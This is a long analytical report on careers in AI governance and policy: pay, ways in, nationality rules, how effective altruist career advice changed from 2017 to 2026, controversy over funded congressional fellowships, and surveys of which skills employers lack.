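The employer can affect pay more than the skill does. Anthropic has advertised a policy job in Paris at €215,000 to €255,000 before shares, which is more than the British institute's best-paid technical grade. METR offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 for its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* job, so technical people who go into auditing don't always take the large pay cut that usually comes with governance work. These jobs differ in seniority, which accounts for some of the gap.

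Job security varies too. The EU posts come with one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total. Congressional staff can lose their jobs when their member loses an election.

Brundage thought people in companies and governments see the newest systems and the real decisions, but have less choice over what they study and find it harder to publish. Academics and charities can speak more independently, but have less money, computing power and inside information. So an expert on model testing might learn more at a company, though more people might believe them if they worked elsewhere.

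Leaving a company doesn't always restore that independence. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that a government or an auditor may distrust a former employee who still owns shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. High pay also keeps some people in a job after they think they should leave. 80,000 Hours considers a company job among the best preparation for work on AI risk, but warns that most jobs there, including many in marketing and product design, mainly speed up AI development. Whether a company job counts as governance therefore depends on the role.

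### Ways in

Congress is unusually open to beginners. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* explains that people can either start straight after university and work their way up, or gain expertise elsewhere and enter at a higher level. A strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. The White House, in contrast, mostly hires people with years of experience.

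Fellowships let people try policy work without committing to it. TechCongress and the rapid response fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science place people in Congress for 10 to 12 months, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*. They therefore offer a narrower choice of workplaces than Horizon.

GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* lasts three months, pays $21,000 and has no degree requirement. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before choosing a research project. Applicants take a 20-minute abstract reasoning test, then a paid work test, then an interview. GovAI assesses the quality of their work, their expertise, their judgement about which research is worth doing, and their fit with the team. The expertise can be in many subjects, including computer science and Chinese studies, so GovAI seems to accept that people can contribute different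 kinds of knowledge.

Research is the easiest path to test at home. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* calls earlier research experience the most important qualification, and suggests writing something and asking for comments from people whose judgement one respects. It advises anyone who has had no encouragement after about a month to stop working alone, though they might still do well with a mentor. Brundage likewise treated written work as the "currency" of AI policy careers and said no formal credential guarantees that a candidate will be useful. Political work has no comparable test, because a person can't find out at home whether a senator's staff would trust them. 80,000 Hours suggests 20 to 30 informal conversations with people in Washington, which at least show whether someone can tolerate the networking.

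### Citizenship and clearance

Nationality rules out some of these paths for many people, whatever their skills. Go Government's *International Students, Permanent Residents, Undocumented Students* says most jobs in the US executive branch require citizenship. Foreigners can't hold a US security clearance, although ClearanceJobs notes that permanent residents occasionally get limited access to classified information for a specific need. Some congressional jobs are open to permanent residents, and many think tanks hire foreigners. GovAI's Washington fellowship accepts only people who already have the right to work in the US.

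According to *Careers*, Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. The common security clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest requires ten. The most sensitive technical work is an exception. The institute's *Research Scientist* advertises a post on chemical and biological risks that is largely restricted to British nationals because of the clearance it needs.

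The EU's AI Office hires only EU citizens who know two EU languages. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that this rule, slow procedures, modest pay and pressure to balance 27 nationalities were holding back recruitment. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The office then had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* suggests that the staff had grown by only about 15 by 2026.

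These rules change the value of a skill. A Brazilian machine learning engineer could apply to the British institute, but not to the EU office or most US agencies. A Brazilian policy expert with no right to settle in Britain would normally be ineligible for all three. Technical training might therefore be more valuable to the policy expert than a general comparison of skills would suggest.

### A list of gaps from 2023

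In 2023, someone who had talked to several AI governance professionals listed the kinds of people they thought five areas of work lacked:

- Model evaluation lacked engineers, people who understood how models might go wrong, and people who could negotiate agreements between companies.
- The governance of computing power lacked people with technical knowledge, especially of hardware, and people who understood regulation.
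- Security lacked security professionals, and one expert also wanted generalists who were willing to retrain.
- Work on what researchers should publish lacked people from fields with dangerous knowledge, such as biology and nuclear technology, and researchers who could combine findings from many fields.
- Public communication lacked good writers and speakers, people who had explained technical ideas to officials, and people who could judge which ideas were worth spreading.

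The method wasn't rigorous, and the list's author expected the priorities to change. But the list is a useful example because all five areas needed more than one kind of person, and every kind was needed in at least one of them.

The AI Office's call shows which of these gaps an employer still wants to fill. It lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including people who can evaluate models, protect their weights or understand AI chips, so the demand in the first three areas has lasted. The Office also wants experts on biological, chemical and nuclear risks, but their job would be to assess the dangers of AI models. The call has no post for work on publication rules, and communication is now a requirement within other jobs. The biggest change is that a law now exists. In 2023, evaluation needed people who could work out what companies might agree to, whereas the AI Office needs lawyers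 and investigators who can find out whether a company has broken the rules.

One regulator's plans can't show what the whole field lacks, and employers advertise for plentiful skills as well as scarce ones. The call doesn't show, for example, whether the security field still has room for generalists who want to retrain.

### Comparative advantage

Even if everyone agreed which skill was scarcest, the most able people wouldn't necessarily all be right to use it. Suppose an engineer and a policy graduate are choosing between two jobs, one in model evaluation and one in a legislator's office. The numbers are invented and represent how much useful work each person would do in a year.

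| | Model evaluation | Legislator's office |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 8 | 5 |
| Policy graduate | 2 | 4 |

The engineer is better at both jobs, but the two produce more in total if the engineer takes the evaluation job and the graduate goes to the office (8 + 4 = 12) than if they swap (5 + 2 = 7). The engineer would give up 8 units of evaluation to do 5 units of office work, while the graduate would give up only 2 to do 4. The graduate therefore has a comparative advantage in office work.

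This result doesn't depend much on which job matters more. The total above counts a unit of office work as equal to a unit of evaluation. If office work were worth three times as much, the better arrangement would produce 8 + 12 = 20 and the swap 2 + 15 = 17. The swap is better only when a unit of office work is worth more than six times a unit of evaluation. So the two of them can often choose well without settling which skill the field needs most.

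The right job for a person depends on who else is available. Suppose a second engineer applies who would produce 7 in evaluation but almost nothing in the office. If the first engineer goes to the office and the second does the evaluation, the total is 5 + 7 = 12, the same as before. If the second engineer were slightly better at evaluation, the first should move to the office, even though the first engineer's own abilities haven't changed. People can't work out their comparative advantage from their own strengths alone. They also need to know who would otherwise get each job, and applicants seldom do.

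### People who combine two skills

Some people conclude that the best career joins two paths. A "bridge" person knows enough about AI to question an engineer and enough about politics to know what an official can use. *The US AI policy landscape* says there aren't enough people with both kinds of expertise, and some employers look for them. Anthropic has advertised for someone with at least eight years in AI or technology policy who can also discuss model development credibly. The British institute's technology chief, Jade Leung, used to lead governance work at OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*

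The argument for people who understand both the technology and government is that a lot goes wrong when specialists pass work to one another. For example, an official asks whether a model is safe, an engineer answers a narrower question about one test, and the official tells a minister that the model is safe. Someone who understood both would notice the mistake.

The objection is that a person who divides their training may end up mediocre at both, and even a small loss of depth can cancel the advantage of combining skills. Suppose, as an invented example, that the value of a piece of advice is its technical quality multiplied by its political usefulness, each scored out of 10. A bridge person who scores 6 on both produces advice worth 36, so two of them working separately produce 72. An engineer who scores 9 on the technical side and an official who scores 9 on the political side could together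 produce advice worth 81 if they understood each other perfectly. They fall behind the two bridge people if misunderstandings reduce that value by more than 11%. But if the bridge people scored only 5 on both, they would produce 50 between them, and the specialists could lose up to 38% and still do better.

Employers seem to want depth in either technology or government, and enough knowledge of the other to work with colleagues. The AI Security Institute describes its *Strategy Lead* job as "bridging worlds", but wants a seasoned operator in Whitehall, the centre of British government. The AI Office primarily wants engineers and treats regulatory experience as an asset.

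Brundage's advice supports the same conclusion. Brundage disliked the label "non-technical" because technical ability is a loose collection of skills, from using a programming language to having tried many AI systems, and people who call themselves technical lack some of them. Someone who knows nothing about one of these skills gains a lot from learning the basics and less from further study. Brundage also told people to read widely but have a niche, since a person who only explores can become a "dilettante" with no substance. A policy graduate might therefore spend a few months learning how people train and test models, but shouldn't expect those months to replace several years of policy experience.

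### What to train more people to do

"It depends" is reasonable advice for one person, but a funder with money for 20 training places can't use it to decide how many should go to engineers. Similarly, hospitals need many kinds of staff, but health ministries still have to decide how many surgeons to train.

In its career reviews, 80,000 Hours recommends both technical governance and US government work, and says of each that it may be the best way to do good for someone well suited to it. Both statements can be true, but they don't help a funder, or a reader who would suit either path, choose between the two.

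The view is also hard to disprove in its loosest form, because almost any pattern of shortages fits it. A more useful, testable version would claim that no single skill is scarce at most employers. If think tanks, agencies, AI companies and auditors all took months to fill technical posts but filled others quickly, the case for technical specialists would be right about the field as a whole, even though some people would still do better in politics.

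Clear communication is the one skill that recurs across the paths. The AI Office asks three of its four kinds of recruit to be able to explain complex technical ideas clearly. The British adviser has to speak to experts and non-experts, and GovAI is especially keen on clear, concise writing. A training programme unsure what else to teach could safely teach this skill. These requirements show that it is useful, but they don't show that it is scarce, because nearly every professional job advertisement asks for good communication.

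A funder could also train some of each kind of person to avoid relying on one theory, but would still have to choose the proportions. Equal shares make sense only if another lawyer would add about as much as another engineer, which depends on how scarce each is.

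## How effective altruist organisations changed their advice, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, 80,000 Hours has changed its advice several times on which of these paths readers should consider first. It began by recommending research, then moved towards expertise inside the US government, and now says that governance is badly short of technical people. Over the same period, the movement's largest funder started paying technologists to work in Washington, which made some of the advice much easier to follow but drew attacks in the press.

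### Research first

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the first guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, in 2017 with help from 80,000 Hours. The guide sorted the work into research, jobs in government and industry, advocacy, and recruitment. Brundage put research first because there were few good proposals to promote. Advocacy might become critical later, but Brundage thought it would probably be years before carrying out long-term AI policy mattered as much as studying it. 80,000 Hours emphasised the same priority in the title of its accompanying interview, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*.

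Flynn, who commented on a draft of the guide, reached a similar conclusion the same year but gave readers different advice. Flynn thought very few people could do the most important research, whereas Brundage told anyone interested to "dive in headfirst".

The guide's case for policy work in general was that it was neglected. Technical research on AI safety had grown quickly, and policy work had fallen behind. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, while much of the rest concerned nearer-term problems such as driverless cars and drones. The guide's "nearly comprehensive" list of places doing serious long-term research had eight entries.

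Brundage already considered a technical background an important and fairly rare asset in policy. His guide advised people without one to read about three AI papers a week until they could keep up in casual conversation with researchers. It also said that people can learn who matters and which issues are not up for discussion only by working in or around governments and companies. The advice therefore covered all three kinds of skill from the beginning, and later versions mostly changed their order.

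### Expertise inside government

In 2019, 80,000 Hours published a long case for building expertise in US AI policy, after talking to three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several outside advisers, as well as AI researchers and foundation staff. It concluded that the US government would probably be a key actor in developing advanced AI, and could either cause or prevent a race in which developers neglect safety. It wanted more people in government who understood AI and cared about its long-term effects, and it hired a specialist, Niel Bowerman, to advise readers who wanted such careers.

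This advice put knowledge of AI first, provided the person also reached a position where they could use it. Recommended routes into the field included top graduate schools in law, policy, international relations and machine learning.

80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) said there was room for hundreds of people. The version revised in July 2023 gives a possible basis for this number. At least 20 senior offices would probably deal with advanced AI, and if one in ten entrants reached a senior post, about 200 people would need to start. Both inputs are guesses. The article also estimated officials' power by dividing the $1.2 trillion discretionary budget among them. It gives $425 million a year for each of about 4,000 political appointees, but the division comes to $300 million. Even the lower figure overstates personal influence, because several layers of officials share control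 of the same money.

The interviews are more informative than the arithmetic. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they had rarely been responsible for remarkably good things, and had more often helped by stopping policies that would have done unintended harm. 80,000 Hours couldn't check these accounts, but if they are typical, an official needs enough technical knowledge to see that a proposal would do harm, and enough standing for colleagues to listen.

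By the end of 2021, 80,000 Hours had published a new review that combined strategy research and implementation into one career with two overlapping parts. 80,000 Hours still considered the main questions too poorly defined for most researchers, and it adopted Flynn's term "disentanglement research". But it steered people who couldn't get a research post towards government, because policy jobs could absorb hundreds of people, whereas until recently a newcomer to research had needed to become one of roughly the 30 best people in the field fairly quickly. It advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning, meeting people and doing research, and to leave specific proposals for later.

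### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and 80,000 Hours rewrote its review the following year, explaining that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had increased interest in regulating AI and that public discussion of catastrophic risks might open opportunities for policy. The new version listed six kinds of work, including outside auditing, which had barely existed when Brundage wrote. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities before their release.

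In the 2023 version, 80,000 Hours put no single skill first, and a reader could have used the review to justify almost any of the paths. It said the field needed technical people, policy people and some who were both, and it called political skill "a huge asset" in most policy jobs. It also thought the world needed more concrete proposals, which is a reason to do research, but several experts had warned it that a lot of governance research might prove useless.

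80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (August 2024) announced that AI governance and policy had moved to the top of the organisation's list of careers, swapping places with technical safety research. Several of its nine reasons described recent changes: there were many more vacancies, governments seemed readier to act, and companies were lobbying against rules meant to reduce risk. Others were arguments that could have been made years earlier, for instance that a technical breakthrough in safety would still need rules to ensure that developers used it.

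The first reason on the list was that many experts had become excited about technical AI governance. The second was that 80,000 Hours knew of many technically talented people who were choosing governance because they thought they could do more good there. Their choices are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 2017 guide had called the move from AI to policy a "particularly exciting" career path and some of them may have been following the organisation's own advice. The emphasis on technical governance also means that the new ranking favoured political skill less than it seems to, since readers with a machine learning degree could follow it by using the same knowledge at a different employer.

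The 2024 update said that AI policy now had "lots of concrete ideas", a year after the 2023 review had complained of a shortage. It pointed to the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order, chip controls and international summits. Many of the ideas it listed, including model testing, information security standards, clearer liability and control of computing power, had counterparts in Muehlhauser's April 2023 list, which the 2023 review had cited. Governments' willingness to use such ideas had probably grown more than the number of ideas.

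### Three reviews in place of one

By 2026, 80,000 Hours had split its general review into separate ones for technical governance, policy research and work in the US government. 80,000 Hours opens the technical review with the chip Nvidia designed to fall below the 2022 export threshold, and says that people with quantitative backgrounds are "badly undersupplied" in governance. The government review opens with the opioid laws that failed to keep up with fentanyl, and gives relationships and expertise equal weight.

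The research review puts research experience first and uses CSET as its example. According to 80,000 Hours, CSET began studying export controls and related subjects in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. Its researchers later testified to Congress, and its founding director became a technology and national security adviser to the president. This is good evidence for Brundage's advice to do the research before anyone asks for it, but one success doesn't show how often such research goes unused.

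80,000 Hours shows its priorities more clearly in its list of careers, *Top career paths*, which marks six of more than 20 paths as a "key bottleneck". Technical governance is among the six, but policy research, US government work and macrostrategy research are not. Macrostrategy research is the path closest to what Flynn had in mind in 2017.

US electoral politics also has the mark, so the mark does not show that 80,000 Hours now ranks technical knowledge above political skill. Scaling organisations, which mainly calls for all-round organisers, has it too. According to a summary of national security careers that appears with 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, many of those jobs need less technical skill than readers might expect, and clear writing, social skills and the ability to brief busy people often matter more.

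### Where the money went

Funders started moving people into government well before 80,000 Hours ranked governance first. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications for a Technology Policy Fellowship. The fellowship trained people and paid for them to work full time in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank, usually for an initial six or 12 months. Applicants didn't need policy experience. The fellowship copied the design of older schemes such as TechCongress and added think tank placements.

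The first class started in 2022. Open Philanthropy supported 15 people, ten in AI and five in biosecurity. Seven of the AI fellows went to think tanks, two to the Senate and one to the federal cybersecurity agency. At least six had done graduate work in computer science, machine learning or physics. One, an astrophysicist who had helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers while working for Nvidia, joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office.

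Open Philanthropy put the cost at $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, including administration and grants to some host organisations. That is expensive for a training programme but not for a year of skilled work in Washington, and the offices paid little or nothing for the fellows' help.

Open Philanthropy had warned applicants that it might not repeat the fellowship, probably because no one had time to run it. The Horizon Institute took over that job. Its numbers have grown steadily, although the published figures count different things.

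| Date | Number of people | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 | Open Philanthropy's first class |
| Summer 2025 | Over 85 | Horizon fellows and alumni |
| December 2025 | Over 150 | People whom all Horizon's programmes helped into technology policy in three years |
| July 2026 | Over 100 | Horizon fellows and alumni |

The two counts of fellows and alumni come from Horizon's calls for applications, one in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* and the other published a year later through Binghamton University. The figure of 150 comes from Horizon's own review of 2025, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Longterm Wiki also lists a 2023 grant of $11.8 million to Horizon from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

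These numbers are large compared with the estimate that about 200 people should enter US AI policy. But Horizon also places people in biotechnology and other fields, and a fellow who spends a year at a think tank is still far from a senior post.

### The attack on the fellowships

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It warned that the network behind the fellows was focused on an AI apocalypse, which might crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Fortune (2023) covered the story within days and described the network's influence as covert. A week after the Politico article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*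 (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several new, well-funded think tanks also had links to effective altruism, and that some wanted limits on the development of advanced models.

The critics made different complaints, which need separate answers. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest, the Washington Examiner reported. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that Open Philanthropy favoured licences for AI developers because only a few large companies, including those in its network, could cope with them.

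Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. The New American, a right-wing magazine, quoted him as saying that Horizon had "originally started the fellowship as consultants to Open Phil", until it could set up its own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing them.

This is a reasonable answer for Horizon's own cohorts but not for the class of 2022, which Open Philanthropy funded and announced as its own. Open Philanthropy told applicants it was particularly keen on people who shared its focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies, though it also looked for aptitude for policy work. Muehlhauser, the fellowship's programme officer, was on Anthropic's board when he proposed licences for the most capable models in 2023. The connection the critics drew was real, but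 none of this shows that any fellow promoted licensing or that Muehlhauser's motive was to protect Anthropic.

Horizon's independence also doesn't answer part of Stretton's complaint. A funder can affect what Congress works on without choosing the fellows. If it pays for AI experts and nobody pays for experts on housing, for example, offices will have more staff time for AI. The same is true of every privately funded fellowship, including uncontroversial ones, so the objection is to letting donors fill gaps in congressional staff.

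Defenders of such schemes argue that lawmakers' offices lack technical expertise. The Chronicle of Philanthropy presented Horizon as a response to lawmakers' difficulty in keeping up with technology, which was already evident with social media and the gig economy. Ending the fellowships would leave offices more dependent on company lobbyists for technical advice. Congress could solve both problems by paying for more experts itself.

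For someone choosing a career, the controversy shows that a community's success in placing people can make each placement less valuable. The Washington Examiner reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analysis informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. It also noted that Matheny had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The newspaper cited these facts as a reason for suspicion, although a careers adviser might cite them as proof that the path works.

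### Shared outlook or outside experience

For all three skills, the fellowships raised the question of whether to prefer people who share the movement's view of the risks. Members often call this "value alignment", meaning agreement between people about aims rather than the technical problem of aligning AI systems.

The case for choosing people who share the same goal is strongest when the work is hard to specify. A person told to "make good outcomes from advanced AI more likely" will have to choose among goals unsupervised, and someone who cares about the same outcome is less likely to choose whatever brings praise or promotion. This was much of why Muehlhauser found it hard to delegate research to outsiders. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* adds that a minority of projects involved information that would be dangerous to spread.

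80,000 Hours warns that people working in government may find it difficult to stay focused on AI safety, because most of their colleagues won't prioritise it. Muehlhauser suggested that people who shared longtermist concerns should build credibility, partly because they might reach positions where they could hire others.

Very few longtermists have senior experience of drafting legislation. If Muehlhauser's few thousand longtermists numbered 3,000, and one in 200 had that experience (a rate invented for this example), there would be 15 such people across all countries and parties, and some would be happy in their present jobs. An employer who wants both the outlook and the experience will usually have to give up one of them, and tends to hire a bright beginner. For example, the four volunteers who founded the Center for AI Policy had no political experience.

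80,000 Hours recommended getting people with extra concern for the long term into government, but admitted in the same article that it didn't know how much this concern would help them make better decisions than a typical talented official. An experienced official who has never heard of longtermism may still see that a testing rule is unenforceable, and may be better able to tell a minister so.

People inside the movement have also criticised the preference, for example in a 2020 forum post titled "Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists". One good objection is that people who agree about aims often share other beliefs, and so make the same mistakes. The 2017 guide is a small example of how closely connected the advisers were. Its reviewers included Flynn, Allan Dafoe and Helen Toner, who all worked in the field, and its appendix contained career advice from Nick Beckstead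 of Open Philanthropy. If they were all wrong about which skill was scarce, the guide's readers, the fellowships' selectors and the next round of advisers might have inherited the error. Consulting someone who had spent 20 years in a regulator could have exposed it.

In April 2025 another forum post, "Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles", discussed the problem from the applicant's side. Such failures have several possible explanations, each with a different remedy. Employers may put too much weight on familiarity with the movement's ideas, in which case they should change how they select. Experienced applicants may describe their work in terms these employers don't recognise, which a few conversations could fix. Or many of the jobs may be junior research posts in which 20 years of management is of little use. In that case the applicants have applied for unsuitable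 jobs, and the organisations may have failed to create posts that would use their experience.

The movement has not relied only on its own members. Muehlhauser, for example, made many grants to outsiders. Three of the 15 profiles of the 2022 fellows mention earlier work at research groups closely tied to the movement, though the other 12 fellows may have agreed with it privately. By 2023, 80,000 Hours said that people who had held senior jobs in other high-stakes industries, or run complicated negotiations, would bring important skills.

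A sensible rule would ask for agreement only where the job depends on it. Someone who decides which policies a funder should support needs to care about the risks the funder wants to reduce. A person negotiating the text of a bill needs to understand the aim and be honest about what they are conceding, but doesn't need a view about the far future. It also helps to separate concern about AI disasters from membership of a movement, because many security officials are concerned but don't belong to one. Since 2023, that combination has been an advantage in parts of Washington.

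### Evidence and events

Events explain the timing of the biggest changes. 80,000 Hours named ChatGPT as the background to the 2023 rewrite, and new laws, summits and vacancies helped put governance first in 2024. 80,000 Hours was right to respond to these events, because a person's chance of shaping a law depends heavily on whether a government is about to pass one. When a government starts regulating, that is good evidence that policy work has become more valuable, but much weaker evidence about which skill makes a person effective at it.

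The guides base their advice on skills mainly on conversations with experts. The 2019 article documented its conversations best, but more than half the interviewees it counted worked for the government, and people who have spent their careers there may overrate what one official can do. The guides have reported a shortage of technical expertise since 2017, even as their ranking of the other skills changed. Demand may have grown as fast as supply, or low pay may have kept qualified people away. Advisers who rely on conversations may also have been repeating an old belief that everyone in their circle shares.

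Some early judgements have held up well. Brundage expected several years to pass before practice became critical, and the first chip controls came five years later. Anyone who started building expertise in 2017 or 2019 had time to become useful, as CSET's researchers did. Brundage also foresaw that advocacy might matter more once there were proposals to advocate, and Green-Lowe was arguing roughly this by 2025.

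When 80,000 Hours later narrowed its whole strategy to AI, it said that it was "taking a bet" that might not succeed. The career advice was also a bet, but after nine years it should have produced some measurable results. The 2026 reviews do not report how many people who followed the earlier advice reached influential jobs, or whether the engineers among them did better than the policy graduates. The 2019 article assumed that about one entrant in ten would reach a senior post. Many people who entered then are now seven years into their careers, so a survey of them could begin to test that assumption.

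## What surveys and employers say is scarce

Since 2017, effective altruist organisations have surveyed the movement's leaders several times about the skills they lack. More recently, a few people have asked similar questions of employers in AI governance and in AI safety more widely, and one has counted three years of job advertisements.

### Four surveys of effective altruist leaders

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports answers from 38 people, most of whom took the survey at a leaders' meeting in Oakland. They worked at organisations such as Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the charity evaluator GiveWell. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports answers from 37 people, who chose up to six types of talent that their own organisation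 would need more of over the next five years and up to six that effective altruism as a whole would need. The table shows how many people named each skill. Not everyone answered every question.

| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole community, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole community, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and policy experts | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
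| Machine learning and AI expertise | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Working out what matters most | 20 | 21 | 10 | 15 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |

The 2017 and 2018 surveys are not good evidence that leaders lost interest in strategic judgement. Demand for "working out what matters most", the option closest to strategic skill, seems to have fallen sharply between them, but the options had changed. In 2017 a single option covered good calibration (knowing how confident to be), wide knowledge and the ability to see what is important. In 2018, 80,000 Hours split this into separate options for setting priorities, broad knowledge and forecasting. Together these got 46 mentions across the two questions, compared with 41 for the single option in 2017, although one person could tick several of them.

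In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours sent a similar survey to 56 people, and 33 replied. Government and policy expertise was again the most cited need for the whole community, with 12.9% of all responses (Rethink Charity, 2019). For their own organisations, respondents most often cited generalist researchers, operations and management.

The latest of the four, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (2024), asked 25 people to rate from 1 to 7 how valuable each skill would be to recruit for across the movement. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, the highest score, while philosophical training averaged 3.0. Government and policy expertise also rated highly, and many technical skills rated lower. The "leadership/strategy" category could include running an organisation as well as choosing its goals, so its high rating may not reflect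 demand for strategists alone. The organisers had also invited people with a particular focus on the movement's brand and funding, and a group of engineers might have given different ratings.

All four surveys covered the whole of effective altruism, including global poverty and animal welfare. In 2024, respondents thought on average that about 27% of the movement's resources should go to AI. So a respondent who asked for more policy experts may have wanted them for work on pandemics or farm animals rather than AI.

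### Why leaders wanted policy experts they weren't hiring

In the 2017 survey, nearly four times as many respondents said the community needed government and policy experts as said their own organisation did. The pattern was reversed for generalist researchers. The numbers barely changed in 2018, but 80,000 Hours had emailed that year's survey to the 2017 respondents, so the two results aren't fully independent.

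The most likely explanation is that the policy jobs were outside the organisations surveyed. Most of these organisations did research, evaluated charities or built the movement, and none was a government department or a legislator's office. A research institute has to hire its own researchers, but it may benefit from a well-informed official in the Department of Commerce without expecting to employ that person.

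Other rows of the 2017 results support this reading. Eight people said their own organisation needed web developers, and eight said it needed people extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism, but nobody said the community needed either. Respondents seem to have answered one question with their vacancies and the other with what the movement lacked, and it already had plenty of programmers and enthusiasts.

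A less flattering explanation is that people know their own vacancies but have to guess about everyone else's. Advisers were already saying in 2017 that policy work was neglected, and 23 people could have produced the same number by repeating that belief, without having noticed a shortage themselves. Few of them were trying to hire policy experts, so few had reason to know how hard it was. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether they wanted policy experts to work in government, join policy organisations outside the movement or found new ones.

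Either way, policy experts who applied to the surveyed organisations because of these results would probably have been disappointed. In a separate 2019 survey of the movement's members, Rethink Charity compared people who had worked at effective altruist organisations with people who wanted to but never had. Government and policy experience was more common in the second group. Rethink Charity cautiously suggested that these organisations might have too many such candidates. If the community did need policy experts, it needed them in governments and think tanks.

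### Sam Clarke's interviews with governance employers

In 2023 Sam Clarke interviewed people hiring for AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies, and also talked to two people about technical work. Clarke described the number of employers as "small" but didn't give a figure. Even so, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, calls Clarke's write-up by far the most comprehensive public post its author could find on what governance employers want.

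Every organisation Clarke talked to was interested in people who could develop policy. Demand was high because opportunities to get useful policies adopted had become more common. Supply was limited because few people can both judge whether a policy would do more good than harm and work out what particular people in a government or company would have to do to carry it out.

Suppose someone proposes that companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Judging the proposal means asking whether tests would restrain careless developers or just reassure the public, which many engineers have never had to think about. Developing it means deciding who runs the tests, at what stage of training, and who can stop a release if a model fails. Strategists may find these details tedious.

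Beyond this shared interest, employers differed. GovAI wanted researchers who could set their own agenda, work without much supervision, and write clear, lasting explanations of important ideas. Rethink Priorities was looking for researchers on computing power, the conduct of AI companies, China, and US regulation. Think tanks needed people who could write a decision memo quickly when an opportunity appeared. Some AI companies wanted staff with the political skill to understand how decisions were made internally and build agreement among colleagues.

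Clarke heard that organisations could contract some of the technical work out to researchers with no connection to AI governance. The people in shortest supply were technical researchers who could answer questions that nobody had yet defined properly. One example was how good decentralised training (training a model on computers in many different places) will get. Many proposed rules assume that the largest models need huge data centres, which inspectors can find. An engineer could measure how much slower scattered computers are, but somebody has to know what the rules are for to decide how slow those computers must be for the rules to keep working.

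Some employers described common weaknesses in junior researchers. The most surprising was that juniors didn't know enough facts. They were comfortable with abstractions, but too few had also learned how a particular legislature works, how companies train their best models, what competition law allows or how the US came to regulate cybersecurity. Juniors sometimes also put too much effort into learning who was working on what within AI governance, which is useful but easy to pick up. Some were held back by their writing, which Clarke thought easier to improve than reasoning.

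This is the most relevant evidence so far because it comes from governance employers and describes actual work. It supports Flynn's view that badly defined questions are hard to staff, but not the idea that a strategist can do without detailed knowledge. But Clarke warned that being "interested in hiring" someone didn't mean a vacancy was coming soon, and described the comments on juniors as anecdotal. A reader also asked which countries the findings applied to, since someone well qualified to develop policy in the UK might be badly underqualified to do it in the US.

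### Later interviews put more weight on government experience

MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Most of the interviews were about technical safety rather than governance. For governance jobs, the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what regulators can do. MATS adds that people can't learn much of this by reading, because it concerns timing, relationships and how to get things through a bureaucracy.

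In the survey *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) similarly reported that employers struggled to find people with policy experience, good chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. The shortage of such Europeans fits the recruitment problems at the EU's AI Office. Barnes didn't say how many respondents named each type.

Barnes concluded that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty for someone entering an AI policy role. That is more than Green-Lowe thought new advocates needed, but much less than most advocates have. Employers filling senior posts ask for more. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, employers said they wanted a policy lead with experience working directly with government, a strong network there and a record of turning technical research into usable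 memos.

BlueDot and MATS both train people for this field, and BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own course. This is a reason to be careful with any claim that candidates lack training. But an interest in promoting training doesn't explain why employers keep mentioning government experience, which neither organization can easily provide.

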